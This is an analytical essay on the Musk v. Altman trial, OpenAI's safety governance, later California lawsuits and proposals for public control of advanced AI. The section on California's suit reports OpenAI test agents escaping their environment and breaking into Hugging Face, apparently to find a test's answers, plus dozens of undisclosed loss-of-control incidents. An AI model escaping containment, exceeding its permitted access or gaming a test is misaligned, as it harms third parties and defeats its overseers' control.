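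These numbers are invented, and the second step gives too much weight to Grok's failures. Companies racing to catch up are often careless, so anyone who already knows that Musk is racing learns less from those failures. A person can also feel both fear and rivalry. The calculation still shows why Musk's founding of xAI is weaker evidence than people tend to think, and why xAI's later conduct adds some evidence.

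The charge also applies to other AI leaders. After the verdict, Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) described a sector consumed by the power struggles and profit motives that its leaders had once warned about. If that is right, Musk's inconsistency may reflect the industry more than his reasons for suing.

Most of what Musk wanted was equitable relief, meaning orders to do, undo or hand over something rather than ordinary damages. American courts can refuse such relief to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but the plaintiff's misconduct generally has to be connected with the claim itself. Running a rival company for profit would hardly qualify as misconduct of that kind, and neither would a chatbot's racist posts. The argument would have been more promising if Musk had used the charity's own researchers to fix Tesla's software. Because of the verdict on timing,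 nobody had to decide whether any of this was enough to bar his claims.

His conduct mattered more for his credibility. The defence's best moment on this point concerned his testimony about Tesla and had little to do with hypocrisy. Musk testified, "No, Tesla is not pursuing AGI," and said that it was only trying to make a car drive itself. According to Oligarch Watch, the defence then showed him a post he had written in March saying that Tesla was pursuing AGI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) found that his three days of questioning had cast "some doubt" on his version of events.

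Doubts about Musk's credibility could have influenced even a verdict on timing, since he was the main witness to his own state of mind. A juror who had caught him contradicting himself about Tesla had less reason to believe that he only saw through Altman in 2022. The jurors haven't given their reasons, and the old emails might have persuaded them even without those doubts.

### Musk's case for building it himself

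Musk's main defence is that the world needs another AI laboratory. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he was starting late but would try to create a "third option" besides Google and the Microsoft-backed OpenAI. By November he was describing OpenAI as "effectively controlled" by Microsoft. This defence fits his old fear of a single company dominating AI.

Each new competitor makes it harder for one company to dominate, but even a good one gives all the companies a reason to hurry, which is the danger Russell described in court. A founder who wanted to balance the others without speeding up the race would have to be unusually careful, or press for rules that slowed everyone down.

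Musk has supported some industry-wide safety measures. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their systems down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The letter is weak evidence that Musk was sincere, because he launched xAI the same month and a pause would have helped a latecomer catch up. His support for the bill is better evidence, because the bill would have bound xAI too, and permanently. Rules can also burden a market leader more than its challengers, but someone using safety purely as a pretext would not have needed to support a law that applied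 to his own company.

Musk has been less cautious as an employer. In February 2026, after two of xAI's co-founders left, he reorganised the company and told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that he added that whoever moves faster will be the leader. Although any chief executive might say this to a shaken workforce, he was talking like someone trying to win the AI race.

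On 6 May, during the trial, xAI also announced that Anthropic, another for-profit AI company, would take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of xAI's large data centres. This decision is hard to fit into either account of Musk. He had previously called Anthropic "evil", but Ostrovsky reports that he now praised its staff for caring about doing the right thing and wrote that nobody there had "set off my evil detector". Strengthening OpenAI's most capable rival made sense if his aim was to keep OpenAI from dominating. He would have been less willing to do it if he had to lead the field himself, though xAI had already moved its own work to a newer site and may just have wanted the rent.

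Since the trial, Musk has given a different reason for building powerful AI. In August 2026 he spoke to the staff of Cursor, a programming-tools company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Landymore, citing a report in The Information, writes that Musk told them AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did.

Landymore thought this made "zero sense", because if nobody will be able to control the technology, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. He added that Musk hadn't even claimed, as Anthropic does, that his company could be trusted to build it more safely than others.

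Musk compares advanced AI to a clever child who must learn good values before growing up, which suggests a way to make sense of the argument. If the first system to escape human control keeps the values its developers gave it, it matters enormously who those developers are. But the argument is coherent only if Musk's company would give an AI better values than its rivals would. The main evidence on that point so far is Grok, which a single faulty software update led to praise Hitler in July 2025.

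## The evidence that safety was also in dispute

The best reason to doubt the control interpretation is the testimony the jury heard from former OpenAI employees and board members about whether the company was careful. Grok's failures can't show that. Even if Musk sued only to hurt a rival, the trial could still have exposed real problems with how OpenAI handled safety.

### Russell on the race to AGI

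On 4 May, Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, made the general case for worrying about AI. AP reported that he listed racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* adds cyberattacks and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that people didn't intend). Russell did not list extinction because the judge had excluded it.

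Russell's testimony on competition was more relevant to OpenAI. If the first company to develop AGI gains a large and growing lead, as he expects, every company has a reason to hurry, because extra testing gives its rivals time to get ahead. He told the jurors that pursuing AGI was in tension with safety.

OpenAI's lawyers used their cross-examination to establish that Russell hadn't evaluated the company's corporate structure or its specific safety policies. This was a serious gap, because his argument applies to every company in the race, including xAI. eWeek concluded that his warning did not by itself show that OpenAI had breached any particular founding commitment.

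The argument also doesn't fit well with what Musk wanted from the court. Removing Altman and undoing the restructuring might have slowed OpenAI, but its competitors would have kept going. Russell himself has called for governments to regulate the whole field more tightly.

### Murati and the safety board

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave much more specific evidence in a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May. She testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks'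 *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

Her answer is strong evidence that the statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that Altman lied. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* quotes the lawyer's question as beginning "As you understand it", and Altman might have misunderstood his own lawyers. But Murati also testified that he was not always honest with her and set executives against one another, so she evidently didn't see this as an isolated slip.

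Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some reason to think badly of OpenAI. But someone with a grudge would have had little reason to volunteer, as she did, that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

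It is less clear what happened to the model, which *The New Yorker* identified as GPT-4 Turbo. TokenFeed, a small website, reports that Murati made sure it went through the safety board anyway. But according to *The Mendocino Voice*, when Musk's lawyer Molo questioned the nonprofit expert David Schizer the next day, Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If TokenFeed is right, the safeguard worked only because one executive checked what she had heard.

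Another model does seem to have been released before its safety review. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. She didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

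Schizer took the same view of the facts Molo asked him to assume. He said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because "what matters is the process issue". This seems right, because nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous, and a review that executives can skip whenever a model looks harmless will sooner or later miss a dangerous one. But neither Murati nor Campbell appears to have told the jury about any harm from these two models, so their testimony is stronger evidence of weak discipline than of unsafe products.

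### A board that doubted its chief executive

The directors who fired Altman in November 2023 had a broader complaint. Helen Toner testified by video that they had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on any one event. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he said he did to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

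Tasha McCauley, also a director, explained what this had to do with safety. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to oversee the for-profit business, and it depended on Altman, the chief executive, for information. She said the directors had little confidence that what he told them allowed them to make informed decisions. For example, he hadn't told them that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT. He had also misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety.

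Shivon Zilis, another former board member, confirmed that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the ChatGPT release. Zilis is close to Musk, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, so none of the three is a neutral witness. But their accounts agree with one another and with much of what was said by Murati, who had wanted Altman to stay.

This testimony makes it hard to classify the case as a dispute about only control or only safety. The directors doubted that they could supervise their own chief executive, which is a complaint about corporate control, but they cared because supervision was the main safeguard that OpenAI's unusual structure offered. McCauley said that if "it all comes down to one CEO" when the public good is at stake, the arrangement is "very suboptimal". Her objection would apply equally to Musk, and she concluded from it that governments should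 regulate advanced AI more strongly.

Campbell's job also combined the two subjects. Her team studied the risks of AGI and worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. Another group, the Superalignment team, worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. OpenAI dissolved both teams in 2024, and Campbell left because she saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted. She told the jury that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. The closures don't prove that the work stopped, since OpenAI could have given it to other teams, but Campbell had also watched the company become "more like a product-focused organization" since she joined in 2021.

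### OpenAI's answer about money

Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, Axios reported. The founders' emails from 2017 support much of this claim. Sutskever said at trial, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He estimated that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, so he has benefited from the structure, but his memo shows that he was willing to criticise Altman.

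Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that building AGI would probably take significant funding, but said that huge amounts of computing power were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These answers are consistent if the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. A laboratory might do that through safety research or by advising governments, at a small fraction of the cost of building AGI. OpenAI could reply that a laboratory without leading models has little influence on how others build theirs.

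TechCrunch pointed out that the founders feared AGI in the hands of a single organisation, and that this fear led them to seek the capital that then divided them and helped create today's race. If so, raising the money made OpenAI better able to work on safety but also gave its competitors a reason to spend more.

The need for capital can explain why OpenAI changed its structure, but not everything the witnesses described. Sending a model to an internal board costs little compared with training it, and telling directors about a product before the public hears of it costs nothing.

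OpenAI had other answers. It publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, and in February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. Its lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This was useful against Musk, but given xAI's record, it is weak evidence that OpenAI's approach is good. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and said that years of hard work had produced an "extremely large charity".

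### Critics who did not back Musk

Campbell testified for Musk and criticised OpenAI, but she thought Musk's company was probably worse. Others had tried for years to hold OpenAI to its mission without taking Musk's side.

Before Musk sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status. *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* describes the group's follow-up letter to Bonta, which cited allegations from Musk's complaint, including that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. Public Citizen wanted a public official to act on this evidence, which is different from wanting Musk to win.

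On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta a 29-page petition. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable obligations and letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from what was meant to be a public good, according to *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

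Less than a week after the petition, Bonta's office announced that it would not join Musk's lawsuit. Mathew (2025), in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the office did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest. In October 2025, Bonta described a "robust investigation" of OpenAI that had lasted a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His office must therefore have been investigating the company for about a year when it turned Musk down, although OpenAI's supporters could easily read the refusal as a sign that the attorney general had no quarrel with the company.

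### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware, Kathy Jennings, had something Musk lacked, the legal authority to act for the public in overseeing a charity. They used it to bargain. In return for not opposing the restructuring they obtained 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's plans. These are the most important for safety:

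- When directors of the for-profit company make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit keeps the right to appoint and remove those directors.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can review OpenAI's development of its technology and stop the release of a product.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
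- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Musk later asked the court for an order requiring "safety-first AI development". The officials had obtained roughly similar commitments six months before the trial began, without having to prove that Altman or Brockman had betrayed anyone.

The critics were only partly satisfied. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked how it would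 keep the foundation independent.

The events of 2023 give Weissman's worry some support. The nonprofit's board had the power to fire Altman and used it, but within days employees and Microsoft had rallied behind him, and the directors who opposed him had gone. Several of the 2025 commitments put similar powers in writing. These powers would matter more than the old ones only if directors could use them against the wishes of the staff and the largest investors, or if an attorney general stepped in to help.

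### The merits of a complaint and the motives behind it

These critics matter to the argument about Musk because none of them was building a competitor to OpenAI. Public officials, unions and charities raised much the same objection to the restructuring as OpenAI's competitors did. If only the competitors had raised it, one might reasonably suspect that it was about competition. The other critics have interests too, since an attorney general may want publicity and an advocacy group may want donors, but they have no interest in seeing xAI win.

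Bonta's two decisions were consistent, because he could doubt that Musk's lawsuit would serve the public and still think the public had a stake in what happened to OpenAI's charitable assets. The reasons for bringing a complaint may affect who should lead the case and what they should get if they win, but not whether a model skipped its safety review.

Murati's deposition, the early release in India and the directors' complaints about Altman count as evidence whether or not anyone believes Musk.

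The safety evidence doesn't show that Musk was sincere, since a competitor trying to hurt OpenAI would naturally choose a real weakness if he could find one. Control could still explain why he sued, but the evidence is a good reason not to ignore the witnesses because of his motives. The jury's verdict on timing didn't settle whether the witnesses were right.

### California's suit over the July break-in

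In July 2026, two months after the verdict, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bonta opened an investigation, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives Bonta's account of the attack, in which hundreds of agents acted together for about two and a half days. As it does for such experiments, OpenAI had removed or left out the safeguards it builds into its public models. It also ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it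 days later. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, then failing to follow its own policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and had disclosed only 27 of them publicly. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling when his office asked for details of the rest.

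Hugging Face found that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, which was modest damage for such an elaborate attack. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Other laboratories may well have the same problem, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI missed warnings about its own agents.

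Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. He wants court orders to end the practices, repayment of money and profits, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found both defendants liable for 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. It might count many more, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. But the orders would probably matter most to a company whose value Ortutay and O'Brien put at $852 billion.

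The restructuring agreement makes the case awkward for Bonta as well. He had signed it a year earlier, and it required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) noted. The committee might have prevented this attack through its power to oversee development, but not through its power to stop a release, since the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released. The lawsuit could show whether the committee failed to use its oversight power or never heard about the danger.

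California's allegations show a public official treating OpenAI's technical control of its systems as a legal problem in its own right. They can't establish that Musk was right in 2024, because the events came later and the complaint is about testing, not promises to a donor. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

### The nonprofits' suit to halt stronger models

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court and asked for much more. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

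Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

1. AI systems improving themselves
2. Developing AGI or superintelligence
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers
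5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups use the executives' own warnings as evidence. They quote Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though great companies would appear in the meantime. They also cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They may be making that claim to show that the companies have already harmed them, since a general fear of the future might not give them the right to sue.

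The nonprofits' case looks harder to win than California's. Bonta can point to an attack that happened and to statements OpenAI made about its safeguards. The nonprofits can also cite incidents, but they are asking a judge to stop an entire line of research largely because of what it might lead to. An executive's estimate of the danger is also a guess, however alarming, and Gonzalez Rogers had kept such estimates from Musk's jury. But she was hearing a dispute about a charity, while the danger is the main issue in the nonprofits' case. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December.

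A similar request by Florida has already had some effect. The state sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

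Public Citizen had once used Musk's allegations to press for an investigation of OpenAI. It is now suing his company too.

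## Who should hold the keys to AGI

Allison Morrow was already dissatisfied with both Musk and Altman in the first week of the trial, when she asked in a CNN commentary which billionaires deserve "the keys to the God machine". She started from Musk's question to the jury, "do you really want Microsoft controlling digital superintelligence?" Morrow thought many people would say no. But she pointed out that Musk's alternative in OpenAI's early days was himself, with a board whose majority he would appoint.

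For the sake of argument, Morrow accepted AI executives' claims that they could build AGI and that it might kill everyone. In that case, she wrote, people should surely have some way to control it. Yet the lawyers seemed to be choosing only among Musk, OpenAI under Altman, Microsoft, and possibly Google, Meta or Anthropic. She objected that this was "the only model" on offer.

It is a good objection, though it runs technical control together with the question of who decides what AGI is for.

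The list was also slightly incomplete, even for this trial. OpenAI already had a nonprofit foundation overseeing it, as Morrow mentioned, and Musk had asked for a safety order that a judge would have enforced. After Morrow wrote, Tasha McCauley raised the possibility of stronger regulation, but a court hearing a donor's complaint had no power to impose it.

### Does the argument need AGI to be real?

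Morrow herself doesn't accept the executives' premise. She called AGI little more than science fiction that companies pass off as a real possibility to get money from investors. She also noted that no two of its promoters define or measure it the same way.

Her complaint about definitions still holds, but later events have undermined the rest of her argument. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) counts the proof among the reasons why excitement and fear about AI have reached new highs. Four months before the proof, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Neither event settles whether AGI has arrived, since nobody agrees on what would count, but investors are plainly paying for real capabilities.

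Morrow argues that if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, a handful of executives shouldn't be the only candidates to direct it. Because the argument is conditional, a sceptic can accept it and still think AI will never become that powerful. The argument also works with a much weaker condition, that AI agents can break into other people's computers, because nobody needs a definition of AGI to ask who may decide to run such agents.

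### Rivals on the same side

Axios reached a related conclusion by asking whether either man could be trusted. Altman attacked Musk's motives, while Musk's lawyers brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, including the payments company Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Axios concluded that neither side had offered a "clean, reassuring story about AI governance". If the only problem is that these two men are untrustworthy, a better chief executive would solve it, but Morrow's objection would remain because the public would have had no say in the choice.

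*Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side*, published in The New Republic soon after the verdict, dismisses the feud as a minor episode. It argues that both men want to keep democratic decisions from interfering with their wealth and power, and that the real opposition to them is local. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In 2025, local opponents blocked or delayed nearly 50 data centre projects worth at least $156 billion. Maine's legislature later passed the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

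The article draws on the journalist Karen Hao, who sees quarrels among the tech elite as a distraction from these local fights. Hao wrote before the verdict that "nothing about this trial or OpenAI's financial structure" would change the companies' "imperial drive" to accumulate data and capital, use up labour and gain influence over the state.

Hao is right that a win for Musk would have done little about most of this. It would not have helped the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, which is suing xAI, alleging that the company is illegally running 27 gas turbines at its data centre near Memphis. But local opposition gives people only limited control over AGI. A town can refuse a data centre, and enough refusals would slow the industry by making computing power scarcer, but the town has no say in what a company does with computers it installs elsewhere. Some people oppose data centres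 because of noise or electricity bills, so the Gallup figure doesn't measure how many want public control of AGI.

"On the same side" is also too strong. Musk supported California's SB 1047 and OpenAI opposed it, so they disagreed about the kind of public rule that The New Republic thinks both men resist. They do share an interest in cheap power and quick building permits, but their quarrel can still be real.

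*The billionaires' duel at the courthouse* (2026), an anonymous essay in the Oakland Review of Books, told readers that the winner of the lawsuit would "one hundred percent not be you". That is slightly unfair, because Musk's final demands would have sent the defendants' gains to a charity meant to benefit everyone, though the public would still have had no vote on how the charity spent them.

### Four alternatives to a chief executive

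Morrow doesn't say what she would prefer. Apart from Goertzel's decentralised network, which would leave no single party in charge, the main alternatives are these:

| Option | Who would decide | What would restrain them | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit board with real powers | The charity's directors | Its legal purpose and the attorneys general | Staff and investors can overpower the directors |
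| Public ownership | A government commission that votes half the shares | Senate approval, rules on conflicts of interest, published votes | The government would profit from companies it has to regulate |
| Regulation | Legislators and a public agency | Elections and the courts | Officials may lack expertise, and companies lobby them |
| International agreement | Governments acting together | Inspections and pressure from other members | Countries may cheat or refuse to join |

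OpenAI's nonprofit directors couldn't make Altman's dismissal last in 2023, so the backing they gained from two attorneys general in 2025 matters. But even a strong board controls only one company, and its directors are bound by a charitable purpose rather than accountable to voters. They also have a great deal of room to decide what "benefit humanity" means.

### Sanders's plan for public ownership

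Bernie Sanders has proposed the most detailed alternative. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including makers of chips, advanced robots and large models. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's percentage.

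The government would receive half of each class of shares, including the special class with extra votes that founders often hold. If those shares gave a founder 60% of the votes, the tax would cut that to 30%.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. They could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The president would appoint the commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. They would have to publish their votes at least once a quarter.

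The appointment process would favor the majority party in each chamber of Congress. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, promises a list of "bipartisan names" from Congress. Under the bill, though, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. No party could have more than four commissioners, but if one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders would choose all seven, including those required to come from outside the party.

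Critics have made nearly opposite complaints about the commission's power. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes "sweeping influence" over the AI sector and beyond. *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership* (Boulard, 2026) reports Bruce Schneier's prediction that "tech oligarchs" would keep control and that the government would gain only a conflict of interest when it had to regulate them. The commission would have more power than Schneier predicts but less than the *Examiner* suggests, because with exactly half the votes it could block a decision but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

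Schneier's point about the conflict of interest is harder to answer. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost the public $700 billion on paper. Officials would have to weigh that loss whenever they considered such a rule.

The bill has another weakness for anyone who, like Sanders, wants the public to be able to slow AI down. It forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. The rule is presumably meant to protect competition, but voting for the same pause at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could well break it. The commission could try to slow each company separately, but each would complain that its rivals had not slowed down.

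Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, Columbia Gorge News reported, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Sharing AI's profits is a more popular idea than sharing control. Ma (2026) reported that Trump hinted he favoured some form of public stake, while his former AI adviser David Sacks opposed Sanders's version. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman met Sanders privately just after the senator announced the plan.

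The bill cites OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" and Musk's call for "universal HIGH INCOME" as evidence of industry support. But government payments don't give the recipients a vote, so Musk and Altman could endorse generous payments and keep all the control they have now. This is presumably why Sanders dismissed such ideas as offering "5% of our profits back into the government".

### Regulation at home and abroad

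Regulation would let the public restrain AI companies without owning them, and one rule could bind every company in the country. But Musk said in July that someone in government without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge whether a company should release a model, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Governments can hire people who have that knowledge, though, and they already regulate medicines and aircraft that most politicians don't understand.

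Political influence may be the bigger obstacle. The New Republic reported that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft together spent $47.1 million on lobbying in Washington in 2025. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund that Brockman helped start, had raised more than $75 million for the midterm elections. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked companies to voluntarily let the government oversee unreleased models. OpenAI gave officials an early look at GPT-5.6 Sol that month but called this a "short-term step".

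National rules also don't bind foreign companies, which is the main reason to want an international agreement. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Governments would probably have to inspect one another's data centres to check compliance. They also want powerful AI for their own security, so a country that suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to cheat too. Even an agreement that worked might leave control of AGI with a few powerful states.

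Altman has also told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. That would amount to the one-company dominance that OpenAI's founders said they wanted to prevent, though Altman may have described the idea without endorsing it.

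### Musk's proposal for peer review

Musk's own proposal, in the interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026, was that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and give one another a week or two to examine new models before release. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. The government would act only as a last resort, if a company was failing to deal with a known security problem. He said this should start "immediately".

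The plan would go further than existing cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that they don't share unreleased models. Musk's xAI isn't a member, so he could have started by having it join.

Musk would give up very little control under this plan. Rivals could examine Grok and complain about it, but they couldn't stop him releasing it. He would also get an early look at their models, which could be valuable to a company that has trained Grok partly on OpenAI's output. A competitor might also exaggerate a flaw to delay a rival, or ignore a real one in the hope that the rival would later do the same for it.

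Reviews before release would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during internal testing. Musk, however, recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

The plan is also weaker than SB 1047, which would have imposed legal duties on developers. Now he wanted companies to police themselves and the government to wait. He may simply have lost confidence in regulators, since he cited their lack of expertise. Still, someone trying to limit his own power would have had more reason to keep his earlier position.

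In September, Musk and Altman both backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026).

### Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits

On 26 April 2026, the day before jury selection, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that power could either be held by a few companies that control superintelligence or be spread among people. He said he much preferred the second and that important decisions about AI should not be "just made by AI labs". He and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, this time with a proposal for the whole industry.

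Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The companies could raise these limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The two wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future.

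Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next word is about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". A model that predicts text well has usually learned a lot, but the score doesn't show whether it will deceive people or what tools its developer has given it, so two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks. They partly allow for this by saying that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

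Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on flexible limits, which can still restrain a company if someone else decides when to relax them, but the proposal doesn't give anyone that job.

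For now, Altman and Brockman could take back any control they gave up. With an independent checker and real penalties, they would give up much more than Musk would under his plan, because the limits would restrict what OpenAI could build as well as what it could release. A leading company would also reach each limit before its rivals. But the proposal is mainly about technical control, so OpenAI could stay just below the limit and still decide what its system was for and who could use it.

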